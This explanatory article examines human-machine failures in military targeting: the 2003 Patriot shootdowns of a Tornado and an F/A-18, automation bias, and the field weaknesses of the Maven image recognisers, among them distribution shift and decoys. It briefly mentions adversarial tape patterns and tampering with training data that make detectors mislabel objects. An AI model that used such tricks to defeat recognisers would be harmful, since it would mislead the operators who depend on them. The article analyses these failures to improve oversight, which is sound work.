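# Human-machine interaction failures in military AI: misidentified targets, hidden faults and misread outputs

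## How people and machines share the work of identifying targets

Armed forces use machines to detect objects, track them, identify them and, increasingly, recommend which ones to attack. People read the results and usually make the final decision to fire. A human-machine interaction failure is a mistake that arises from this shared work, such as when an operator believes a wrong label, rejects a right one, misreads a correct display or never learns that the equipment has a fault. Such failures have killed airline passengers and allied aircrew. The US Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapons, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), lists "faulty human-machine interaction" among the causes of weapon failure, alongside human error, malfunctions, coding errors and enemy decoys.

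Machines helped people identify targets before military AI existed, but AI has expanded their role. In the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, American forces struck more than 1,000 targets with the help of Palantir's targeting platform, the Maven Smart System, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from CSIS, a Washington research institute. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said in March 2026 that humans always make the final decision on whether to engage, as reported in Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets*. His statement explains who authorises a strike, but not how much of what that person saw came from a machine or whether anyone could have checked it in the time available.

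### The systems involved

Automated air defence is the oldest of the technologies discussed here. The US Army's ground-based Patriot system and the US Navy's ship-based Aegis system track aircraft and missiles by radar and guide interceptors towards them. Both identify objects largely by preset criteria such as speed and location, and both can fire without further human input if the crew has chosen that setting.

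Image recognisers are programs that learn from labelled pictures to find similar objects in new ones. The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017 to bring such AI to its forces, when drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. According to Lawfare, early users mostly added Maven's detections to the software they already used to view drone footage.

A decision-support system gathers data and recommends or ranks options, while a person decides. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) traces such systems to the 1970s, when engineers built them from intricate decision trees. Machine learning later replaced much of that hand-written logic with patterns drawn from data. The Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven, is a decision-support system. Image recognition is only one of its feeds, and Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024.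 *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that every US regional command uses it, and *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that an October 2026 licence opened it to the whole Marine Corps. Maven also contains large language models, programs that learn from huge bodies of text and produce text in reply. Analysts can ask them questions in ordinary English, have them work through uploaded documents, or use them to look for patterns across thousands of image detections.

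### One aircraft, from sensor to decision

When an aircraft flies towards a warship, the ship's radar sends out pulses and picks up the echoes. The crew does little at this stage beyond choosing settings and search areas, and most errors have physical causes. Weather can produce false echoes, and the horizon can hide the aircraft.

Software then joins successive echoes into a track, the record a system keeps of one detected object, with its number, position, speed and label. Everyone further along the chain works from the track, so if the software merges echoes from two aircraft into one record, the crew may reason correctly about an object that does not exist. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes a function that Aegis crews can switch on to remove tracks from the display when they fit preset criteria for false ones, such as weather clutter. This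 makes the screen less crowded, but it would also hide the track of a real aircraft that fit the criteria.

The next step is classification, which gives the track a label such as friend, unknown or hostile. On both Patriot and Aegis, an operator can assign the label by hand or leave it to the system. The evidence is much the same either way: where the object is, how fast it is moving, what signals it gives off and how it responds to identification friend or foe (IFF). In IFF, the ship sends a coded radio query and a friendly aircraft's transponder sends back the right reply. A correct reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but no reply is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because a transponder can be broken, switched off or set to the wrong code, and an airliner has no military codes to answer with.

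The US Navy knew about this weakness. In a 1991 training manual that Kahn and colleagues quote, it warned crews that the IFF equipment might be working improperly and told them to get as many units as possible onto the contact. But if time was short and no correct reply came, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". The instruction is understandable for a crew whose ship could be destroyed within a minute. It also means that crews under time pressure may label a contact hostile because data is missing, and a person who sees only the label cannot tell that this was the reason.

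The system then shows the track as a symbol on a screen, perhaps with a priority or a recommendation to engage. A symbol can convey little about how old the data is or how uncertain the identification was. The Department of Defense requires the interfaces of its autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to give feedback on system status and to show clearly which actions the operator must take and which the system will take. Without this information, an operator may wait for the system to do something that the operator must do.

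The operator then forms a belief about what the symbol represents, such as a fighter approaching to attack. That belief is based on voice reports, intelligence warnings and the operator's expectations as well as the display. Even with correct data, an operator can reach the wrong conclusion by reading the altitude of a different track or hearing a colleague confirm what everyone already feared. The commander then weighs the belief against the rules of engagement (the standing orders on when force is permissible) and the risk of waiting. A commander who fires on an "unknown" track may know that nobody has identified it but judge that waiting is worse.

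Some check should still be able to stop a mistake after that, such as a radio call to the aircraft, a second sensor or an order to hold fire. A check is more useful if it draws on information the earlier steps did not use. A second officer who approves the target after looking at the same label on the same screen adds no evidence.

Maven uses images and databases instead of radar. Computer-vision programs find possible targets in satellite or drone imagery and put a yellow box around each. Analysts review and validate the labels. A user picks a target, and the software proposes and ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could hit it, with the time, distance and fuel each would need. The user orders the strike in the same interface and watches the effects through surveillance feeds, as CSIS describes from the Pentagon's public demonstrations. This last review comes too late to prevent a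 mistaken strike, and it can confirm a hit on the intended building without showing whether the building was labeled correctly.

Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who was Project Maven's founding director, has said that analysts used to spend about 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. Software now does most of the gathering, which is a large gain, but analysts who no longer handle each source probably have fewer chances to notice that one is out of date. Outdated information was at issue in the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran.

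### Approving a shot and supervising with a veto

In a "human in the loop" arrangement, the operator must approve each action, so the weapon does not fire if the operator does nothing. In a "human on the loop" arrangement, the operator supervises with a veto, and the weapon fires unless the operator intervenes. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* roughly matches these arrangements to two official American categories. The first is the semi-autonomous weapon, which engages only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The second is the operator-supervised autonomous weapon, which selects and engages targets by itself but lets operators end the engagement before it does unacceptable damage.

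Patriot and Aegis can each operate in a mode where the crew must act to fire or in one where the system fires unless someone stops it. Patriot's semi-automatic engagement mode identifies and ranks threats but leaves the decision to engage to the crew. Its automatic mode fires at whatever meets the set parameters. If the crew is distracted, a real missile may get through in semi-automatic mode, and a shot at a friendly aircraft may go ahead in automatic mode.

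Requiring a person to approve each engagement is often safer for anyone who is not an enemy. But the official definition of a semi-autonomous weapon allows the machine to find, track, identify and prioritise targets and prompt the operator about them, provided the operator decides which to select. All the evidence behind that decision can therefore come from the machine. In some of the 2003 Patriot shootings at friendly forces, the system was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the engagement of a wrongly identified track.

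The technology does not determine the person's role. The American firm Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must make the final decision on each target, which is approval. Policy can also give the software more of the work. Rozouvan, in *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, reports from conversations with Palantir that parts of the software behind Maven can run automatically, to the point where a person approves a target and the system connects sensor to weapon.

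Some critics would drop the terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" altogether. In control engineering, a loop means that a sensor measures the effect of an action and the result is used to correct the next one. *Humanwashing* (2026) argues that decision systems have no such feedback, so saying that a human is in or on the loop conveys little about who controls what. The objection fits targeting well, since no later correction can undo a strike. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, adds that a human in front of a machine can give a false sense of security and even make matters worse. Her example is the F/A-18 fighter, whose pilots keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch because manual correction makes a crash more likely. The example shows that human control is not always safer, but a catapult launch is a narrow task with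 a known right answer, unlike identifying an unknown aircraft.

American policy also avoids the term "in the loop" and calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase with no agreed definition. The White House told the Pentagon in 2026 to review and update the directive within 90 days. A draft defence bill from the Senate Armed Services Committee would write the phrase into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The directive covers only weapon systems, so a platform that recommends targets but does not fire on them may well fall outside it.

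### Relying on the machine too much or too little

In a hypothetical case, an analyst reviews drone images in which a recogniser labels vehicles as missile launchers or water tankers. The recogniser labels 95 of every 100 vehicles correctly in clear air and 60 in blowing dust. The analyst, working alone, labels 80 correctly in either condition.

On a dusty day the recogniser labels a tanker as a launcher, and the analyst approves the label although the water tank is visible in the picture. This is automation bias, which means relying on a machine more than its accuracy warrants. It is called an error of commission because she acted on a wrong label. Later the recogniser puts no box around a real launcher under netting, and she never looks at that corner of the image. This is also automation bias, but it is called an error of omission because she missed something the machine did not flag.

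The next morning is clear. Wary after the previous day's mistake, she overrules a correct "tanker" label and reports a launcher. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion, which means rejecting a machine's advice when following it would have been better. The term doesn't cover rejecting a wrong label, which is part of a reviewer's job. Her distrust puts a water tanker on the target list, just as misplaced trust did, although people sometimes treat distrust of the machine as the cautious error.

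Calibrated trust means relying on a system according to how accurate it is in the current conditions. The analyst would rely on the labels in clear air and on her own eyes in dust. If she were always moderately suspicious of the labels, she would be less accurate in both conditions. To calibrate her trust, she would need to know how accurate the system is in each condition and recognise which one she was in, and a real operator may not know either.

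*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) treats automation bias and aversion as distinct, in that strong automation bias rules out aversion, but a person without automation bias is not necessarily averse. That seems right about a person's general tendency. But over a few days one analyst can easily make both errors, as the invented analyst did, because a bad experience with the machine in one set of conditions changes how she treats it in another.

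### Why both explanations are usually true

Suppose the tanker wrongly labelled in the dust had then been struck. The strike would have required both the recogniser's error and the analyst's approval of the label. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reached a similar finding about Patriot in 2005. According to a 2024 study by Kahn and colleagues, the board described a series of failures, "some human and some machine", and faulted the system's operating philosophy, protocols, displays and software. Designers and commanders made most of those choices long before any crew operated the system.

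The two explanations do call for different repairs. A better classifier will not help if the crew would have fired whatever the label was, and retraining the crew will not help if even an attentive crew could not have seen the error on that display. Investigators need a moment-by-moment record of what the screen showed and what the crew did to tell these cases apart. Little of that information is public for current AI systems, and Wood and colleagues acknowledge that many details of these systems are classified. Much of the best evidence comes from detailed public investigations of several accidents with older automation.

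It is disputed how far evidence from air-defence systems such as Patriot applies to image recognisers. Wood and colleagues warn that a criticism of one kind of military AI will not always hold for another. When a system with preset rules misidentifies a friendly aircraft, engineers can find the criterion that the aircraft met, but a recogniser that learned from examples has no written criterion to inspect. The pace also differs, since an air-defence crew may have seconds to judge one track, while a targeting analyst faces a long queue of images. But Kahn counts the military's decades with highly automated systems as relevant experience, and she has a good case where human behaviour is concerned. Patriot operators and Maven analysts both have to judge labels without having seen how they were produced, and with limited time and means to check them. Misplaced trust among Patriot crews is therefore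 good evidence of how people treat labels, although it is a poor guide to how often an image recogniser will mislabel a truck.

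## How Patriot batteries mistook friendly aircraft for missiles in 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, Patriot batteries engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), they stopped at least eight and probably the ninth. US Army batteries also shot down two allied jets, a Royal Air Force Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing the three people aboard. Each time, the crew's screen showed an incoming missile and the crew believed it. Writers on military automation often cite the two cases as examples of automation bias. The investigations only partly support that reading, more so for the F/A-18 than for the Tornado.

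### How the system recognises a missile

Patriot's software classifies a track by comparing the object's movement with stored criteria for each kind of threat. The Cove, a professional-development site of the Australian Army, says the system analyses factors including speed, range, altitude and angle of descent. Heading also matters, because a missile aimed at the battery flies straight towards it. If a track meets all the criteria for one kind of threat, the software labels it as that threat, even if the object is something else.

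A Patriot battery shot down the Tornado after classifying it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on a radar's emissions and so would probably have been aimed at the battery itself. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British board of inquiry, Patriot recognised such missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. This criterion is sensible because missiles don't answer IFF queries, but it means that a dead transponder both removes an aircraft's proof of being friendly and makes it look more like a missile.

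Patriot's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles in 2003 were wide enough to cover the many types available worldwide. The British board thought they should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. Suppose, for example, that an enemy's only known anti-radiation missile dives at 30 to 40 degrees, while the types sold worldwide dive at anything from 5 to 60 (these numbers are invented). The narrow range would miss a secretly bought missile that dived at another angle, while the wide range would catch it but would also cover an aircraft coming down to land.

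Once Patriot has labelled an object, it can also fire at it automatically. Hawley, an engineering psychologist, worked on Patriot for more than 35 years and led the Army's study of its operators after the shootdowns. His *Patriot Wars* (2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an American anti-missile system of the 1970s meant to meet a nuclear attack at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, where the air is more crowded and misidentification is more likely. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it advised crews not to use automatic mode. But ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a crew to work through each step by hand, so crews switched to automatic mode in the 1991 Gulf War. The Army came home with what Hawley regards as unwarranted trust in that mode.

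### The loss of Tornado ZG710

ZG710 was the second of a pair of Tornados returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time. A Patriot battery nearby was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. As the Tornado began its descent, its flight profile met the system's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, and a symbol on the battery crew's display indicated that one was coming directly at them. The crew sent an IFF query and got no answer. They had about a minute to decide, and fired. The interceptor hit the aircraft at just under 18,000 feet and killed the pilot and navigator instantly. According to The Cove, three minutes passed between the first wrong label and the impact.

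The IFF exchange had failed at both ends. On the aircraft, groundcrew had checked Mode 4, the encrypted form of IFF, before engine start and found it working, and the navigator checked the switches at the proper times in flight. But the board found no firm evidence that the transponder had answered any query during the mission. It thought a power failure was the most likely explanation, and it learned that some power failures might give no warning in the cockpit. The crew could follow the RAF's procedures for flying home with a broken IFF only if they knew it was broken.

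The battery's Mode 4 equipment worked, but nobody had loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted identification mode that all coalition aircraft used. The board counted this as a contributory factor. Mode 1 may not have saved the Tornado, however, since a power failure that disabled the whole transponder would have prevented that reply too.

The battery's communications equipment was also still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery. They therefore had little except their own radar to check the label against. The board thought that more information would have made them more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF. The Cove adds that the other Tornado's transponder was working. If the crew had known that their "missile" was one of two aircraft on a published approach to a friendly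 base, they would have had good reason to doubt the label.

The board listed eight contributory factors. One was the routing of aircraft, because the published procedures did not account for where the Patriot batteries were or which way their missiles would fly. Another was the crew's training. The Army had taught Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and their exercises had covered generic threats but not how to recognise false alarms. The board found that if the crew had held their fire, the system would probably have reclassified the track when the aircraft's flight path changed. The decision therefore looks worse in hindsight than it could have looked at the time, because if the symbol had been right, waiting for more evidence would have let the missile hit them.

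US Central Command, which ran the war, investigated separately. It found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" within the existing procedures and rules of engagement, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). It found no negligence and disciplined nobody. Its officials attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder, but the British defence minister Caplin (2004) told Parliament that there was no single cause, and named the wide criteria and weak rules of engagement as well as the transponder. The British account is more useful because some transponders will always fail, and the criteria and rules made that failure a reason to shoot.

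### The F/A-18 near Karbala

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted a second look before any launch. According to Hawley, they kept batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so the system could select a target but not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

Shortly after midnight on 2 April, two Navy F/A-18s were flying south from a bombing mission over Baghdad. CNA (2018), a research organisation that analyses operations for the US military, reconstructs what the radars showed. An E-3 surveillance aircraft tracked the jets by radar and reported them as friendly. Patriot also tracked them but labelled them "unknown", and it did not link its tracks to the E-3's. It then classified the lead jet as a ballistic missile that would land inside the area it was defending.

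The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes what happened next, based on Central Command's summary. One battery reported a missile to the battalion's command centre, which marked the track as a missile. Seconds later a second battery, nearer the front, detected the same thing and concluded that it was the target. Each report made the operators more confident that the missile was real. The officer directing the battle from the command centre then gave the order that Hawley quotes: "Bring your launchers to ready."

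In semi-automatic mode, the order to bring the launchers to ready would have prepared them without firing. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, and only the launchers' standby status had kept the system from firing. When the order came, the first available launcher fired. Hawley says the officer only wanted to prepare, and either didn't know what mode the batteries were in or forgot it under pressure. Commanders had added the standby safeguard after the Tornado shootdown, but it depended on everyone remembering that a launcher brought to ready in automatic mode could fire without a further order.

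Investigators have never fully explained why a missile appeared on the screens. False missile tracks had been appearing at batteries in the region for weeks. *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004) describes one case in Kuwait before the invasion. Riggs, a television reporter embedded with the battalion, watched soldiers focus on one such track until an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, threw open the door and shouted at them not to shoot. The soldiers told Riggs they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18.

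The leading explanation is that overlapping radars interfered with each other and produced false tracks. A radar calculates distance as half of what its pulse could have travelled by the time the echo returns. Postol, in *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft*, showed how this could go wrong when two similar radars in the same operating mode track one aircraft. One radar may mistake a pulse sent by the other for its own echo and time it from the wrong moment. If the two radars' pulses are a ten-thousandth of a second apart, the distance is wrong by roughly 15 kilometres, and a "ghost" appears that far from the aircraft. If the gap between the pulses drifts, the ghost moves too, at a speed that may have little to do with the aircraft's. Software that searches for fast objects on ballistic paths could well mistake the ghost for one. Postol called his explanation a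 guess, but Hawley also attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference between radars.

If that is right, the agreement between the two batteries was much weaker evidence than people in the command centre thought. Ghosts of this kind arise when several Patriot radars track the same aircraft, so a second Patriot radar is a poor check on the first. The E-3 was a much better check, and it identified the jets as friendly.

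Accounts differ on what the interceptors were launched at. In CNA's reconstruction, Patriot misclassified a real jet's track. In Hawley's, the track was false and corresponded to no real object, and the interceptor's seeker, which switches on near the expected target, searched for a missile and found the F/A-18. Tighter criteria could keep a jet from being classified as a missile, but they would do little against a false track whose recorded motion matched a missile's. The disagreement may never be settled. According to Riggs, none of the battalion's data recorders was working that night, and the Defense Science Board conceded that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes of these incidents.

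### How much of this was automation bias?

Hawley counts automation bias, or over-reliance on the automation, as a major contributor to both shootdowns, and says the Army had expected its crews to trust the system without question. He also argues that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, because nobody present is able to overrule it.

It is hard to say, however, what a more sceptical crew would have noticed in the Tornado case. The crew trusted the system more than it deserved, but the symbol, the flight profile and the lack of an IFF response all indicated a missile, and the cut-off battery had no other source to check them against. Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, a study of how software contributes to military accidents, concludes that even experienced operators could not have reduced the risk by much with so little time and information. That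 slightly overstates the case, since the board thought a delay would probably have saved the aircraft. Still, the crew would have had to hold fire on a hunch, against their training, while a missile was apparently heading towards them.

The criteria and the rules of engagement contributed more to the shootdown. The Tornado might never have been labelled a missile if the criteria had been fitted to Iraq's own missiles, and stricter rules would not have allowed the crew to fire on the label alone. The Cove reports that the battery was under "weapons tight", an order that allows fire only at targets identified as hostile. The machine's label supplied that identification, so the order could not protect an aircraft the machine had misidentified.

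Missing links between systems contributed to both losses. The Defense Science Board found that the communication links and the means of matching tracks between Patriot, the E-3 and the Navy's Aegis ships were "simply not there", although people tended to assume that these systems routinely shared and matched their tracks. It said a battery could be "very much alone". The board also found that Mode 4 IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. A third shortfall was Patriot's largely automatic way of operating, with crews trained to trust the software. This suited a heavy missile attack, but friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to 1. The board thus treated the crews' trust as part of the system's design, and recommended new software, displays and training to give operators more control.

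The operators' deference to the machine explains more of the F/A-18 case. CNA says that the Patriot operators had access to information identifying the jets as friendly but had not been monitoring it, and that the operator who gave the order had not examined the track first. Riggs's sources say that pressing one tab would have shown whether the object was moving at the speed of a missile or an aircraft. Nobody looked partly because the Army had let operators get out of practice. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had trained mainly on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to track everything else in the air had "atrophied".

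Riggs's unnamed sources describe two occasions when crews held their fire. About 100 miles to the south, officers at a battery called Alpha saw the other F/A-18 change on their display from an unknown track to a ballistic missile. They had orders to launch, but they waited, looked more closely at the flight data, and did not fire. Alpha's crew had the same kind of equipment as Echo, the battery that had shot down the first jet, and was in the same battalion, but it was further from the front and had more time. The following day, Echo's screens showed fifteen ballistic missiles at once. Echo had lost contact with the command centre and had the authority to fire, but its officers held back because they no longer trusted the system. That was the right decision that day, since the tracks were probably friendly aircraft, but a crew that distrusts its display may also ignore a real missile.

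Automation bias is a weaker explanation for the order to bring the launchers to ready. If Hawley is right about what the officer meant, the officer believed the false track but had not yet decided to shoot at it, and he was mistaken about what his order would do. A crew that was properly suspicious of the label could have made the same mistake. Central Command's version, as the Post reports it, is less favourable to him, because in it the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. The centre violated "proper procedures for obtaining launch status", according to the summary as quoted in NBC News Clone's *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, a weak source because it is a rewritten copy of a news report. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer because he had not stopped the engagement after launch. Hawley thought this was hindsight, and Central Command announced that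 no disciplinary action was warranted.

Some researchers would move the blame away from the crews altogether. McCarthy's (2013) MIT thesis on the Tornado, *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, starts from the premise that operator error is a product of the working environment. The premise helps correct inquiries that look no further than the last person to touch the controls, but it can't explain why Alpha's officers checked the data and the command centre did not, unless the extra time accounts for the whole difference. Ding looks further back, to a software procurement process in which soldiers tried the system only when it was nearly finished and too late to change. He notes that the Army's own study after the shootdowns began by examining how alert Patriot operators were and ended with a warning against blaming them too much.

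The best support for Ding's view is how much the Army knew beforehand. Its testers had found that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but the Army had neither corrected the fault nor taught crews about it. Ding acknowledges that false ballistic-missile tracks are harder to foresee at the design stage, but a battery in Jordan had encountered them before the invasion. According to an internal Army report that Riggs quotes, nobody told the Patriot units in Kuwait that were supporting the Marines.

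## Why image recognisers fail in the field, and what their confidence scores mean

An image recogniser stores what it learned from example pictures as millions of numbers, rather than as written criteria like Patriot's. Those numbers mean little to anyone who inspects them, so to find out when the recogniser will mislabel a truck, engineers mostly have to run it on pictures of trucks and count the mistakes. The results are reliable only for similar trucks in similar pictures.

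### From image to label

The recognisers discussed here are object detectors, programs that locate and name objects in a picture. A detector that searches drone pictures for missile launchers receives each picture as a grid of pixels, each represented by a few numbers for brightness and colour. If a pixel covers 30 centimetres of ground, a ten-metre truck is about 33 pixels long and 10 wide, and the detector must tell a launcher from a water tanker using those 330 or so pixels.

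The detector puts the grid through many layers of arithmetic. Early layers respond to simple patterns such as edges, and later layers respond to combinations of these, such as a row of wheels or a long tube on a flat bed. The detector uses these patterns to propose candidate boxes, often thousands in one picture, each around a spot that might hold an object. For each box, it calculates a raw score for every class it was trained on, such as launcher, tanker and bus.

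Many detectors turn raw scores into percentages with a formula called softmax. It raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each raw score, then divides each result by their sum, so the percentages always add up to 100. Raw scores of 6 for launcher, 2 for tanker and 1 for bus become about 403, 7 and 3, so launcher gets 403 out of 413, or 98 percent.

Last, the detector drops every box whose best score is below a threshold that someone has chosen. Where several boxes overlap on one object, it keeps the one with the highest score. The analyst sees the boxes that remain. A lower threshold shows the analyst more of the real launchers, but also more buses and tankers labelled as launchers. If the threshold is 50, a launcher that scored 49 has no box, just like bare ground, so the analyst can't see that it fell just short.

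Project Maven's first users had this problem in Somalia. In an interview in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a history of the project, said the software assessed each video frame separately, so its boxes flickered on and off. For example, if the threshold were 50, a truck that scored 52, 48 and 51 in successive frames would lose its box in the second frame and regain it in the third. The software also flagged far too much, and the analysts found it distracting and soon stopped using it.

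The numbers inside the layers come from training. The program labels an example picture, compares its answer with the label a person gave, adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over many pictures. Bad labels therefore produce a bad detector, and Maven's team struggled to get good ones. As Manson told The Wire China, the team had access to several years of stored drone video but couldn't integrate it with current systems. Volunteers from the armed services labelled footage inconsistently, and some wrote expletives on it in frustration. Commercial firms then tried, with mixed success. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which oversees part of Maven, now has a $700 million contract for labelling alone.

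### When the field differs from the training pictures

A detector learns whatever separates the classes in its training examples, including features unrelated to the object. If most of the launchers in the training pictures stood on sand, the detector may treat sand as evidence of a launcher. Nobody would notice this in the desert, but the same launcher would score lower on a green hillside. Engineers use the term "distribution shift" for any such difference between the training data and the data in use.

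Jack Shanahan, the Air Force general who oversaw Project Maven, described a mild case in 2017. In remarks reproduced by UAS Vision, he said a real location might have more scrub, fewer buildings, or animals that had not appeared in the training videos. The software still worked, he said, but the team needed the first five days of a deployment to refine it.

The software performed worse in later deployments. In the Philippines, where the objects were different and the background was largely green, accuracy fell to 30 percent or lower, according to Manson's interview with The Wire China. In Ukraine in 2022, the algorithms couldn't recognise tanks, or objects in snow, and detection scores fell to between 10 and 30 percent. They also failed to distinguish tanks that had lost their turrets, so they were no use for assessing battle damage. Counting wrecks as working tanks overstates the enemy's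 strength and may lead a commander to fire a second weapon at a tank that is already out of action.

Manson recounts in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) that the team fixed some of this by gathering more satellite pictures, including some of the long line of Russian tanks on the road to Kyiv, and having its vendors retrain the algorithms, which they tried to do overnight. Scores began to recover. But retraining required time and fresh pictures of the enemy's equipment in that terrain. An armed force can't count on having either in the opening days of a war, when it may most want AI's speed. Arthur Holland Michel, a UN disarmament researcher quoted in Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, expects the battlefield always to vary more than the data engineers use to build and check a system.

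Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argued in April 2026 that a targeting algorithm in a new environment will give confident, wrong answers that neither the operator nor the system can flag in real time. The claim that neither can flag them seems too strong. An operator can see that a detector has failed when it finds nothing in a snowfield full of tanks, and the Americans helping Ukraine did notice. The warning fits better when a detector keeps producing the usual number of boxes with the usual scores but more of the boxes are wrong, because the operator would see nothing unusual on the screen.

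Light, weather and viewing angle can cause a similar shift within one theatre or one afternoon. *Using analysis-ready data to train more accurate and consistent object detection models*, a blog post by the satellite company Maxar, lists a low sun, a steeply slanted view and extensive cloud as conditions that can make vehicles hard for both people and machines to detect. A truck looks like a rectangle from straight above, but a camera at a low angle captures its side, and a wall may hide half of it. A low sun adds a shadow that can be longer than the truck. At sea, Manson says, a drop of spray can interrupt tracking on a vessel with only one camera.

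Other sensors help when cloud obscures the view. Maven takes in radar and infrared data for this reason, according to *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of Bloomberg's reporting. However, a truck in a radar image is often a cluster of bright points, so a radar detector must be trained on radar images and will have its own error rate. An analyst who has learned how far to rely on the detector's boxes in photographs has to learn this again for radar.

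### Camouflage and decoys

An enemy can also cause a shift on purpose. Netting breaks up a vehicle's outline and hides its shadow, and mud or branches cover its distinguishing parts. A launcher under a net may match the training examples so poorly that the recogniser never draws a box around it. An enemy can also use decoys, which are cheap objects that match the examples well.

In late 2020, soldiers of the Army's 18th Airborne Corps and a group of Marines held the first of a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. In an early success for Maven, they used an algorithm to find a tank in commercial satellite pictures of an Army base in North Carolina. The tank was inflatable, according to Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets per hour*, though other accounts call it a decommissioned one. If it was inflatable, the algorithm did what the exercise required,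 but it would presumably also identify an enemy's inflatable decoys as tanks.

Changing the confidence threshold doesn't help much. A lower threshold finds some of the launchers hidden under nets but also produces many more false detections. Good decoys score as high as real launchers, so a higher threshold doesn't filter them out. Analysts need other evidence to tell the two apart, such as engine heat, tracks in the mud or radio signals.

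Much smaller changes to an object can also alter its label. Americans for Responsible Innovation cites researchers who stuck pieces of tape on a stop sign in a particular pattern, which made a recogniser label it as a speed-limit sign with high confidence. A person would still see a stop sign with tape on it, so human review is a better defence against this trick than against an inflatable tank, which may fool the analyst too. The group also warns that an enemy could tamper with the training data so that a detector consistently mislabels one kind of vehicle. It gives no battlefield example of either method, and both are much harder than making a net.

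### How accurate is Maven?

The widely cited accuracy figure for Maven comes from Bloomberg's reporting in early 2024. According to the summary in *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time in tests, while human analysts working with the 18th Airborne Corps did so 84 percent of the time. Maven's success rate was lower outside deserts, which dominated its training data. The 24-point gap is hard to interpret without knowing the kinds of object, the number of pictures and how long the analysts had for each. If they took a minute and the software took a fraction of a second, the software could still be well worth having for a first search despite its lower accuracy.

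In December 2017, Maven's software labelled people, vehicles and buildings in video from a small ScanEagle drone in the Middle East. A few days into the trial, it was right about 60 percent of the time. After about a week and several updates, it was right roughly 80 percent of the time, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*, which cites the news site Defense One. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) reports that more than half of the detections were wrong in the early work in Somalia. These figures come from different places and probably from different measures, so they can't show whether Maven improved between 2017 and 2024.

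Part of the difficulty is that "accuracy" can mean either the share of real launchers that the software finds or the share of its launcher labels that are right, and a detector can do well on one and badly on the other. Kraus's figure is the share of labels that are right. Manson's 10 to 30 percent for Ukraine seems closer to the share of real targets found, since she was describing tanks that the algorithms failed to recognise, but she didn't define it.

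The Somalia detections also produced one of the project's first successes. During a live raid, an algorithm picked out a person hiding in the bushes whom none of the human screeners had spotted. A detector that is wrong more than half the time can therefore still be useful when missing a person is dangerous and someone checks every detection, but it would be a terrible basis for firing without that check.

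Information since the Bloomberg report is vaguer. AFCEA's *18th Airborne Corps' 'Tricky' AI Journey* reports that in August 2024 Brigadier General John Cogbill, the deputy commander of the 18th Airborne Corps, gave Maven a "C" and said the corps would welcome any system that performed better. Every 90 days, he said, the corps has people watch its analysts confirm Maven's labels, such as "tank", and compares the results with a baseline from 2020.

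Regular measurement is much better than none, but this method probably overstates the software's accuracy. An analyst who has already seen the word "tank" may agree too readily. If the check covers only objects that Maven has labelled, it leaves out every tank that Maven missed. A stricter test would have analysts label the same pictures without seeing the software's answers, then compare both sets of labels with a record of where the tanks really were. Manson says Maven's team struggled to test its algorithms partly because it had no human baseline. The team also argued that a direct comparison was unfair, because the software could search far more territory than any person.

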